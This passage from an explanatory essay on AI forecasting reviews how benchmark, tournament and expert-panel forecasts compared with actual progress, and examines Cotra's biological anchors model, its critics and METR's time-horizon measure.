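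The size of the MATH error was partly due to chance. Google published Minerva, the model that scored 50.3 percent, on the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7 percent, so if the deadline had been one day earlier, the same forecasters would have been too optimistic. A model that DeepMind had published in March set the MMLU record, so that result did not depend on the same coincidence.

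The prizes were small, about $80 per participant for each benchmark over the four years, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter. So Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record and an interest in AI, which worked without that limit. Samotsvety also underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark. The score reached in June 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

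Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for June 2023. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), he reported that the MATH result, 69.6 percent, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, so neither surprised him much. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better. The Hypermind forecasters had an extra month and could have read his published reasoning, but the MMLU result again fell far outside their range. He had warned them about their MMLU forecast, which had a median of 72.5 percent, because he calculated that combining two existing methods would already give 74.2 percent.

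Two good forecasts are a small sample, but Steinhardt also checked the reasoning behind them. He had expected most of the gain on MMLU to come from larger models, and it did. On MATH, he had identified most of the sources of improvement but forgotten that newer models would also train on more data. The year before, he had judged his colleagues' foresight by their casual conversation. He now thought experts could forecast AI fairly well if they gave numerical forecasts and had an incentive to be accurate, although the experts who volunteer to do so may be better informed than the rest.

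### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A much larger test ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts to forecast dangers from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. They first answered alone, then in teams, and the institute paid them for persuading others as well as for being right. They made their last changes on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT came out. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had been settled, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the forecasts on them.

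Four of the 38 questions were about AI benchmarks. The table shows the probability each group gave to each actual outcome, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
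| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities for the four outcomes gives about one chance in 32,000 that all four would happen. For the experts, the figure is about one in 500. These figures exaggerate the failure because they treat the outcomes as independent, when the rapid improvement of language models lay behind all four. It is fairer to say that each group made one large mistake, and that the superforecasters' mistake was larger.

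The Olympiad result surprised nearly everyone. Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had not thought a gold medal likely, though both took advanced AI far more seriously than most people did. In an earlier public discussion, Yudkowsky gave AI at least a 16 percent chance of winning one by 2025, and Christiano gave it 8 percent.

During the first round, Minerva raised the record score on MATH to 50 percent. Many superforecasters missed this, and as a group they put only a 5 percent chance on a score above 55 percent in 2024. They later raised their forecasts, but the final ones were still too low. Steinhardt found that one forecaster had cited his first-year results as a warning "to not underestimate future progress".

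The experts' better score calls for caution because those who stayed in the tournament were probably more interested in AI than the average specialist. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and the discussion beneath it, about 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, where the dangers of advanced AI are a common subject, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

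### What training would cost

Forecasts of spending were worse than forecasts of test scores. The organisers asked how much developers would spend on the largest single training run. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that the superforecasters' median for 2024 was $35 million and the experts' was $60 million. The superforecasters expected about $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050.

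OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, while the tournament was still running. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, though that figure may cover more than the one training run. Even so, OpenAI had probably spent close to the superforecasters' 2030 figure before they submitted it. They could not have known this, because OpenAI did not announce GPT-4 until March 2023.

Their expectations for growth are harder to excuse. Going from $35 million to $100 million in six years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, and tripling over the next twenty years takes about 6 percent. Epoch AI's model used rates of 34 to 91 percent, which would lead to between $200 million and $1.7 billion by 2030 even from a $35 million start.

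Some of the low forecasters argued that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years, that companies were cutting their budgets, or that a shortage of text would keep models small. Others said that cheaper chips and better methods would offset the added cost of larger models. That is a reasonable argument about the cost of a given level of performance, but it assumes that developers would keep the savings instead of training larger models. The experts began with much higher figures than the superforecasters and lowered them after the discussion, which made their forecasts less accurate.

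Discussion also affected the two groups differently on AGI. One question asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance that he would do so by 2030, and the experts 9 percent. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the spread of the superforecasters' dates shrank by 42 percent during the tournament, while the spread of the experts' dates roughly tripled. Superforecasters may defer to one another because their colleagues are usually right about politics and economics. According to the same account, there is little evidence that superforecasters' skill carries over to technical questions.

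### Forecasters against a trend line

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute also compared them with two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the existing trend. On average, individual forecasters beat neither. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change algorithm, but it did not beat the trend algorithm.

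This result gives less support than it seems to for the claim that measured trends already pointed to rapid progress. Months of argument among skilled people did no better than extrapolating a trend, but the 38 questions covered every subject in the tournament. Many concerned quantities that move slowly, and others asked about unlikely events that did not happen. An algorithm that predicts no change does well on such questions, but it would have failed badly on MATH.

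The trend algorithm would also have had trouble forecasting MATH scores. The record was 6.9 percent in August 2021 and about 7 percent just before Minerva, so anyone extending that line in early June 2022 would have predicted almost no progress. A trend line would probably have helped with training costs, which had a longer history. The tournament supports extrapolating trends in general, but it does not show that AI trend lines gave accurate forecasts.

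The participants expected green technology to advance much faster than it did, so they were not simply timid about technology. In 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

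### Accuracy and views on long-term risk

The institute had hoped that scores on short-range questions would show whose long-range judgement to trust. Long-range forecasts differed widely, with the median expert giving a 6 percent chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause and the median superforecaster 1 percent. The gap was widest over AI. But accuracy on the 38 short-range questions had almost no correlation with views on any of the long-term risks. The most accurate quarter of participants were not reliably more or less worried than the rest.

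The scores could not settle the matter because the people most concerned about AI and those least concerned gave surprisingly similar answers to 45 shorter-range questions. If two people agree about the next three years but disagree about the next eighty, the outcomes of those three years cannot show which of them is right. The superforecasters' poor forecast on the Olympiad question is a reason to doubt their 1 percent estimate for AGI by 2030, which concerns the same technology a few years later. It is much weaker evidence about extinction, which also depends on whether people can control AI.

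### The expert panel

The same institute started a more regular survey in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel, known as LEAP, which questions 339 experts about AI every month, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. These four groups of experts gave very similar forecasts, which would be surprising if economists were as sceptical and company staff as excitable as people often assume.

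One of the first questions concerned FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems that might take a mathematics doctoral student several days. The median expert expected AI to score 75 percent by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50 percent. About 23 percent of the experts expected at least 90 percent by then. Todd, a member of the panel, reported in October 2026 that AI had reached 94 percent in September, more than four years before the question's date. The median expert also gave AI a 20 percent chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2030, and a 60 percent chance by 2040.

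The panel's forecasts of the time horizon were little better, although they covered a much shorter period. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year. The best measured figure when the survey opened was an hour and a half. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median forecast of 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the progress the panel expected by December had already happened.

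The superforecasters had begun to catch up by then. They expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks at that success rate by 2028, two years before the date the experts gave. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, they raised their estimates of AI's impact on society by 2040 about twice as much as the experts did.

The panel remained cautious about AGI. The institute defined it as AI that outperforms a highly skilled professional on at least 90 percent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and a median date of 2050 if they did. The date with even odds is later, probably in the late 2050s, once the 20 percent chance of no such agreement is included.

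One LEAP result that people quote as a probability is actually a forecast of a vote, as titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. The Forecasting Research Institute described three scenarios and first reported that experts gave a 23 percent chance to "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI outdoes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. But it had asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that this scenario was the closest match. Someone certain that 23 percent will choose the rapid scenario and someone who thinks this only a little more likely than not would both write 23. The wording in the institute's *Introducing LEAP* now matches the question.

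### Todd's scoring

Todd compared forecasts from LEAP and elsewhere with about eighteen months of events. He concluded that experts had underestimated progress, and that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it more.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
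| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The revenue figures are useful because they don't depend on a laboratory test. Customers were paying for AI sooner than forecasters had expected. Even *AI 2027* forecast that the largest company would be earning only $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' combined revenue at the end of 2026 may be too high.

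He gives two reasons for his errors. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and he could not tell in early 2025 whether that would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. Second, he misjudged low scores. When a score grows by a steady proportion, the step from 2 to 4 percent is as large as the step from 10 to 20, but he had treated it more like a step from 10 to 12.

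Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025. Other people who had made similar corrections still underestimated the pace of progress. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) made new predictions in mid-January, and by early March its time-horizon prediction already looked clearly too low.

Todd chose which forecasts to score, which matters because many of them come from mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers and AI has improved especially fast. He had also argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so his verdict supports his own view, although he scores himself as harshly as anyone. He does note that most people correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on economic output or employment by now. LEAP's questions on other subjects will take longer to settle. In 2025 the median expert expected driverless cars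 to provide 20 percent of American ride-hailing trips by 2030, up from 0.27 percent at the end of 2024, and that may prove too optimistic.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a survey about the end of 2025 and found that most of the median forecasts were close. Respondents expected a score of 40 percent on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7. They were further off on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks (60 percent against an actual 72.6), and on Cybench, a test of hacking skill (62 percent against 82). Although all three forecasts were too low, some groups were evidently able to forecast a year of AI development quite well.

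### Company leaders

According to Todd, the people who expected too much were mostly the heads of AI companies, and they were off by only a little. He suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, a listener would have done well to assume six to eighteen.

In March 2025, Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks prominent predictions, marks this forecast as missed. By Todd's rule, a reader would have given it until September 2026. Whether it had come true by then depends on whose code one counts. Amodei did not say whether he meant the most advanced AI companies or all programmers, and many businesses adopted AI much more slowly than the companies that make it.

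Technology leaders fare worse on the website than in Todd's assessment. By September 2026 it had settled five forecasts and judged only one correct, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four it judged wrong were Amodei's, Hinton's about radiologists, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site features the loudest predictions, which are probably bolder than most. It also counts a forecast that comes true a year late as wrong, whereas Todd would call it nearly right. Musk's was wrong by either standard, since there is still no system that matches people at everything.

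Something expected in six months that takes eighteen is only a year late, but the wait is three times as long. Nobody knows whether longer forecasts will slip by a year or by the same proportion. In January 2025 Amodei said that AI would be better than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. A one-year slip would move the later date to the end of 2028, while tripling the wait would move it to the end of 2033, still well before the median LEAP expert expects AGI.

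## Forecasts built on computing power

Forecasters in 2021 had only a few years of benchmark scores to extrapolate from, but a much longer record of computing power. OpenAI had counted the operations behind AI systems going back to 1959, and a few forecasters tried to use such counts to predict when advanced AI would arrive.

### What the trends measured

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated the training compute of well-known systems, from AlexNet, which won a 2012 image-recognition contest, to AlphaGo Zero, a successor to the program that beat Lee Sedol at Go. Over that period the compute in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months and grew more than 300,000-fold. If it had doubled every two years, roughly the pace of Moore's law for chips, it would have grown sevenfold.

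When a paper described its network in enough detail, OpenAI counted the additions and multiplications for one training example and multiplied by the number of examples and passes. Otherwise, it estimated compute from the number of chips and the days they ran, usually assuming they ran at a third of their top speed. The two methods agreed to within about 7 percent for AlexNet. OpenAI hoped its estimates were right within a factor of two or three, which is a small error compared with a 300,000-fold rise. From 1959 to 2012, compute doubled about every two years, and the AI winters barely affected that rate.

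OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the growth would soon stop, and it publicly warned people to prepare for systems far beyond those of 2018. But it gave no date for them, and it added that past trends could not show how long the growth would last "or what will happen while it continues".

*On AI and Compute* describes its writer's first reaction to the growth in computing power, that powerful AI must be closer than people thought. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) called the pace "astoundingly fast" and asked what would happen if experiments kept growing at that speed. Cost was the obvious obstacle. OpenAI estimated that the hardware for the largest runs cost a few million dollars and that the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on hardware. A cost that started at $5 million and doubled every 3.4 months would reach a trillion dollars in five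 years. Cheaper chips could delay that point only briefly.

The growth slowed almost immediately. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* found less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, when OpenAI's trend implied about ten. Epoch AI later concluded that OpenAI had overestimated the growth rate, and found signs that the trend was already breaking when OpenAI published it. Training compute has since grown by a factor of about 3.6 a year, doubling every six and a half months.

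In January 2020, OpenAI researchers published scaling laws for language models. They trained models of many sizes and measured each one's error in predicting text it had not seen. The error fell along a smooth curve called a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute cut it by about the same percentage. This was a better reason than the 2018 chart to expect larger models to improve, because it connected compute to how well the models performed.

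The 2018 chart showed how fast developers were adding compute, and the scaling laws showed how prediction improved with more of it. To get a date for AGI from these results, a forecaster also has to know how much compute a model needs to do a scientist's work, and no experiment had measured that. Gwern Branwen's essay on scaling used human skill at predicting text as the target, and Ajeya Cotra used the human brain.

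### How Cotra arrived at 2050

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Open Philanthropy, a funder whose grants depended partly on how soon AI might arrive, asked Cotra in 2020 for a report on human-level AI. She posted it that September as *Draft report on AI timelines* and asked readers not to share its charts widely because many of the numbers were still changing. The report is more than 200 pages long, including appendices.

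Cotra asked when a single project would be able to afford the compute to train a transformative model, meaning a single model whose copies would together count as transformative AI. She assumed that developers would use the methods of 2020 on a much larger scale. Her condition for the date can be written in one line:

spending × operations per dollar = operations needed with 2020 methods ÷ gain from better algorithms

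The model compares the compute a project can buy, which rises each year, with the compute the project needs, which falls as algorithms improve. Its forecast is the year in which the two are equal.

The hardest quantity to estimate was the number of operations needed. The brain proves that general intelligence is possible, so Cotra asked how much computation had gone into "training" a brain. She found six defensible answers, which she called biological anchors, and weighted them by plausibility. The figures below come from Epoch AI's guide to the model.

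| Anchor | What developers would have to match | Median number of operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Everything a brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from tasks of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same brain-sized network, with tasks of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
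| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with tasks of 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | Everything animals have computed since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | Much more than any anchor suggests | not given | 10% |

Cotra gave the three neural-network anchors 65 percent of the weight. For each, she multiplied the operations a brain-sized network performs per second by the number of training examples it needs and by the length of each example in seconds. She estimated the number of examples from how data requirements grow with network size.

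She called the length of an example the "effective horizon length", which is roughly how long a model has to work before its trainers can tell whether a small change made it better or worse. (METR's time horizon is a different measure, which describes a finished model.) A next-word prediction can be judged in about a second, but a research project may take months to succeed or fail. If models must learn research from whole projects, training takes vastly more computing power than if they can learn it in small steps. Karnofsky notes in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) that the report's technical reviewers found this the most contentious part.

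GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations to train. The middle of Cotra's distribution lies near the medium-horizon anchor, so a transformative model would need 100 billion to a trillion times as many. Karnofsky estimated that in 2021, training a brain-sized model on the hardest tasks would have cost around a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world.

Cotra expected three trends to close the gap:

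- Better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years, up to a limit that differed between anchors.
- The price of compute would halve every two and a half years, and level off after falling by six orders of magnitude.
- Spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, until it reached 1 percent of the GDP of the richest country.

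Cotra's model gave an 8 percent chance that transformative AI would be affordable before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100. Its median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She thought the model probably overstated the chance of transformative AI by early dates, because regulation or other obstacles could intervene, and understated the chance by distant dates, because researchers would probably have found other routes by then.

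Cotra's model could produce earlier dates than the people supplying its inputs believed. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* took the predictions superforecasters made about compute prices and spending in the 2022 tournament and put them into the model. It gave about a 35 percent chance of transformative AI by 2070, whereas the median superforecaster, when asked directly, gave 3.75 percent. Their forecasts of slow growth in compute therefore explain only part of their scepticism. They must also have doubted that this much compute would be enough, or distrusted the whole approach.

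### Revisions before the new measurements

Cotra revised her median in August 2022, from about 2050 to about 2040, a drift of −5. The main reason was that she no longer thought a model would have to do nearly everything a remote worker does. She now thought that automating most AI research would be enough, since the resulting systems could help to automate the rest. She had also found that her figure for operations per dollar in 2020 was almost ten times too low. At the growth rates in her model, correcting that mistake alone would make the forecast two or three years earlier.

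In her original model, AI did not affect the trends that produced it. Tom Davidson, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, changed this in a January 2023 report by adding two feedback loops. As Astral Codex Ten explains, investors who see impressive demonstrations pay for larger training runs, and AI speeds up the research that produces better AI.

Davidson kept Cotra's method for estimating how much compute AGI would need. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), he then divided AI research and chip design into many tasks. His best guess was that going from automating 20 percent of them to automating all of them would take 10,000 times as much effective compute. Partly automated research would achieve that increase faster than human researchers alone, and the median date moved from 2053 to 2043.

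### What the measured rates did to the date

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, looked back at the model. It drew on a review of Davidson's model by John Crox, who had used Epoch AI's measurements for 2020 to 2025. Physical compute in the largest training runs had grown by a factor of about 3.6 a year, and better algorithms had made each operation about three times as useful each year, so effective compute had grown by a factor of about 10.7 a year. According to Alexander, Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year.

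In a simplified calculation, changing the assumed growth rate of effective compute moves the forecast by about ten years. If AGI needs twelve orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-3, and growth is steady, the wait in years is 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth factor. At 3.6 times a year, the wait is 12 ÷ 0.556, or 21.6 years. At 10.7 times a year, it is 12 ÷ 1.029, or 11.7 years. Counting from 2020, AGI would arrive in about 2042 at the slower rate and about 2032 at the faster one. The calculation leaves out Cotra's limits on each trend, her range of anchors and Davidson's feedback loops.

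But the figure of 3.6 for the old models looks too high. Cotra assumed that spending would grow by a factor of 1.41 a year after 2025, that compute would become 1.32 times cheaper each year, and that algorithms would improve about 1.3 times a year. Together these multiply to 2.4 a year. At that rate, growth of twelve orders of magnitude would take 31 years, until 2051, which is close to her median of 2052. Alexander also gives 3.6 as the measured growth of physical compute alone, so he may have copied a number from the wrong column. Cotra expected spending to grow faster before 2025, which would raise the average somewhat.

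If 2.4 is closer to what she assumed, her forecast of effective compute was even further off than Alexander thought. Her largest error is still in algorithms, which improved by a factor of 3 a year instead of 1.3, but physical compute also grew almost twice as fast as her rates for the years after 2025. Alexander credits her with forecasting spending and chip prices quite well, and notes that she left out a third factor, the length of training runs. When companies train a model for longer on the same chips, its training compute rises.

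Crox changed two things in Davidson's model to get AGI in 2030, though Alexander attributes that date to Epoch AI's numbers. Faster growth, which had been measured, moved the date for full automation of the economy from 2040, the starting point in the online version of the model, to late 2034. This was about half of the shift to 2030. Most of the rest came from Crox's guess that AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5 percent of the tasks in AI research, which Crox called the more debatable change. In Davidson's model, this guess implied that full automation would need almost four orders of magnitude less compute than he had assumed.

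### One study of image classifiers

Cotra's main source for algorithmic progress was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They rebuilt six image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 and trained each until it did as well as AlexNet. The newest needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet. Across the six, the compute needed halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year.

Cotra then slowed this rate to a halving every two to three years. She reasoned that many researchers had worked directly on image classification, a narrow task with a clear score, but nobody could work directly on reducing the computing power needed to train a transformative model because no such model existed. Progress might also depend on solving several separate problems, such as vision, language and movement. She wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and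 had spent less time on them than on any other part of the model, and she expected many readers to want different numbers.

Her caution added to the error but did not cause most of it. Even the unadjusted rate of 1.7 was far below the 3 that Epoch AI later measured. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task by 2019, and researchers had already found most of the large savings. According to Alexander, later research showed that algorithmic progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. Training the most capable models is a hard task, and much could still be improved.

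The only other systematic study she knew of was one Katja Grace published in 2013. It covered six fields, mostly outside machine learning and mostly before deep learning took off. A colleague's summary of its results suggested a halving every 13 to 36 months, which would have supported her estimate.

### The critics

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that better numbers could not fix the model. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) begins with an imaginary conversation in 1988, in which he tells Hans Moravec why nobody can use computing power to predict when AGI will arrive. The date depends on how much computing power exists, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at that level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the computing power, but they have no good measure of the knowledge and know almost nothing about how the requirement falls as knowledge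 grows. He illustrated this with a joke law, under which the IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were certain to be true, nobody could calculate the date of the disaster without knowing the IQ needed today.

Yudkowsky also thought that the brain was a poor guide to what a machine would need. Most neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a chip performs billions of sequential steps in that time. Evolution had also had little time to make general intelligence efficient. He reasoned that someone who understood intelligence well could therefore build a mind that used much less computation than a brain. He expected researchers to find such methods before brute force became affordable, so he thought a forecast of 2050 was too late.

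Holden Karnofsky found the model more informative than any other forecast. In December 2021 he argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that the failure of older forecasts based on biology did little to undermine this one. Yudkowsky had invoked Platt's Law, and Cotra's median was indeed thirty years ahead. That match is suspicious, but it does not identify an error in her reasoning, and each of her estimates could be checked individually.

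Karnofsky's main defence of the model, in Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, is that it gives an upper bound on when AI will arrive. If developers will be able to afford the brute-force method by about 2050, a cleverer method can only make AI arrive sooner, so AGI in 2030 would not contradict the model. The defence is logically sound, but it makes the model less useful as a warning, because someone planning in 2021 needed to know how much sooner AI might come. Karnofsky also used the model as more than a bound. Although he suspected it was too conservative, he wrote that his own best guesses about the date were similar.

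So far, events have partly supported both sides. AI improved mainly because developers used more compute and better algorithms, as Cotra assumed, and Alexander argues that no new approach of the kind Yudkowsky expected has appeared. But critics of Alexander's article point out that from 2024 companies made models much more capable by letting them compute for longer before answering, which Cotra's model had no term for. Alexander considers this too small a change to count as a new approach. He grants, though, that Yudkowsky had a sound argument for a date before 2050, because either the existing methods would succeed quickly or people would have decades to find better ones.

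Nostalgebraist, who had been wrong about larger language models, made a better criticism of Cotra. He argued that her model was a complicated way of assuming that Moore's law would continue. Given enough decades of cheaper computing, almost any requirement becomes affordable, even one based on the whole of evolution. Alexander replies that every forecast has background assumptions, and that on current trends AGI will probably arrive before Moore's law can break down. But nostalgebraist also argued more broadly that the result of a 200-page report might depend on one or two inputs. He mentioned almost as an aside that the input for algorithmic progress had a weak basis, and that input turned out to matter most.

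Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, explained why this weakness was not visible in the model's results. Cotra had used a wide range of values for the compute that AGI would need, but single values for how fast compute would get cheaper and algorithms would improve, so the final probabilities did not reflect her uncertainty about those rates. With her other rates unchanged, raising algorithmic progress from 1.3 to 3 times a year moves the simplified date from 2051 to 2036. The model would have given much more than an 8 percent chance of arrival before 2030 if she had allowed for any rate in that range. Hobbhahn also correctly judged that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed, although he had two more years of data.

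Uncertainty about the rates could also have made the forecast later. In early 2022, a critic argued that the price of computing was halving every three and a half years, more slowly than Cotra assumed. Cotra's own conservative version used that figure, a lower limit on how cheap compute could become, and other pessimistic inputs, which gave a median of 2100. A range that reflected this uncertainty would have given more probability to both very early and very late dates.

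### The argument over credit

Alexander thinks the model deserves a good deal of credit because Cotra was right that compute would drive progress, that developers would spend enormous sums on it, and that improvements in algorithms could be measured as a multiple of compute. He thinks she would have published a startlingly early forecast if she had got one more number right.

Her opponents answer that the compute needed for AGI was the difficult part, and that she had no sound way to estimate it. They mock the evolution anchor, for which she assumed that the average ancestor had the brain power of a nematode worm and that about 10^21 of them were alive at any time. Alexander replies that this anchor and the lifetime anchor roughly cancel out, and that the most plausible anchor alone gives nearly the same date. He thereby defends her estimate, but does little to answer doubts about the method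 behind all the anchors. He also says it is hard to tell whether the average came out well by design or by luck.

It is also too early to say that Cotra's model did well, because nobody will know how much compute AGI takes until someone builds it. When Alexander calls the corrected model's date of 2030 plausible, he means that it agrees with what informed people believed in early 2026. Those beliefs are also forecasts, and people may have formed them partly by using models like Cotra's.

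In a comment on the *Draft report*, Daniel Kokotajlo called it the best thing anyone had written about AI timelines and compared it to a climate model, as opposed to a line drawn through past temperatures. But he thought Cotra had greatly overestimated the compute needed. He later recalled changing each input in her spreadsheet to what he believed and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky objected that if the same model can produce 2030 or 2050, its users are probably choosing inputs to fit a date they already have in mind. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his views, and that he hadn't chosen inputs to fit them.

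A commenter on Astral Codex Ten similarly suggested that if Cotra had started with the right figure for algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable. The commenter did not accuse her of dishonesty, but noted that her 2022 revision moved in the same direction as opinion around her, and that she attributed it more to thought and conversation than to events. Alexander had considered this explanation and came to doubt it, because she had only one suitable study of algorithmic progress to choose from. The commenter replied that the 2022 revision had shortened the forecast in about five ways, none of which was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress, so she could have adjusted other things in 2020. Neither can show what she would have done with different data.

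### What someone could have calculated in 2020

The simplified calculation can separate what people could have known in 2020 from what they measured later. Each row of the table assumes that AGI needs twelve orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-3 did.

| Rates used | Growth per year | Years needed | Date, counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 2.4 | 31 | 2051 |
| Cotra's, but with the 2020 study's rate for algorithms left unadjusted | 3.1 | 24 | 2044 |
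| Cotra's, but with the later measured rate for algorithms | 5.6 | 16 | 2036 |
| All rates as measured from 2020 to 2025 | 10.7 | 12 | 2032 |
| OpenAI's 2018 trend for physical compute, continued without a break | 11.5 | 11 | 2031 |

A forecaster who took the best published figures at face value in 2020 would have predicted advanced AI in the 2040s. That was earlier than the date of around 2060 that AI researchers gave in surveys in 2016 and 2022, but still at least 20 years away. To predict the early 2030s, a forecaster would have needed measurements that did not yet exist, or would have had to guess that the existing ones were far too low.

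The last row extends OpenAI's 2018 trend, which would have given a forecast of 2031. That is close to the date that the measured rates imply, but the reasoning would have been wrong. Growth in physical compute had already slowed, and faster algorithms happened to make up the difference. A careful forecaster should have noticed the slowdown in 2021, and would then have moved the date later just before an earlier date began to look more likely.

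The trends available before ChatGPT therefore justified taking seriously the possibility that AGI was near, though they did not establish it. In 2020 Cotra's model put the chance of affordable transformative AI by 2031 at 10 percent. She published that figure with her reasoning, but most discussion focused on the median. A reader who disagreed with a single input could change it and see the date move by ten or fifteen years.

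## Forecasts built on the length of tasks AI can complete

Cotra's 2020 model relied on a guess about how much compute a scientist's work would take. Since March 2025, many forecasters have instead used METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks that finished models can complete. The trend is easy to extend, and over the following twenty months, people who extended it moved their forecast dates later, then much earlier.

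### How METR measures a time horizon

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), METR assembled 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that take a person from about a second to 30 hours. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

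METR hired professionals with about five years' experience to do most of the tasks against the clock. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, or a researcher's estimate where METR had none. Each model then tries every task about eight times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

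Here t is how long the task takes a human, h is the model's horizon, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the term in brackets is zero and the chance of success is 50 percent.

By this measure, GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. Across the leading models from that period, the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months.

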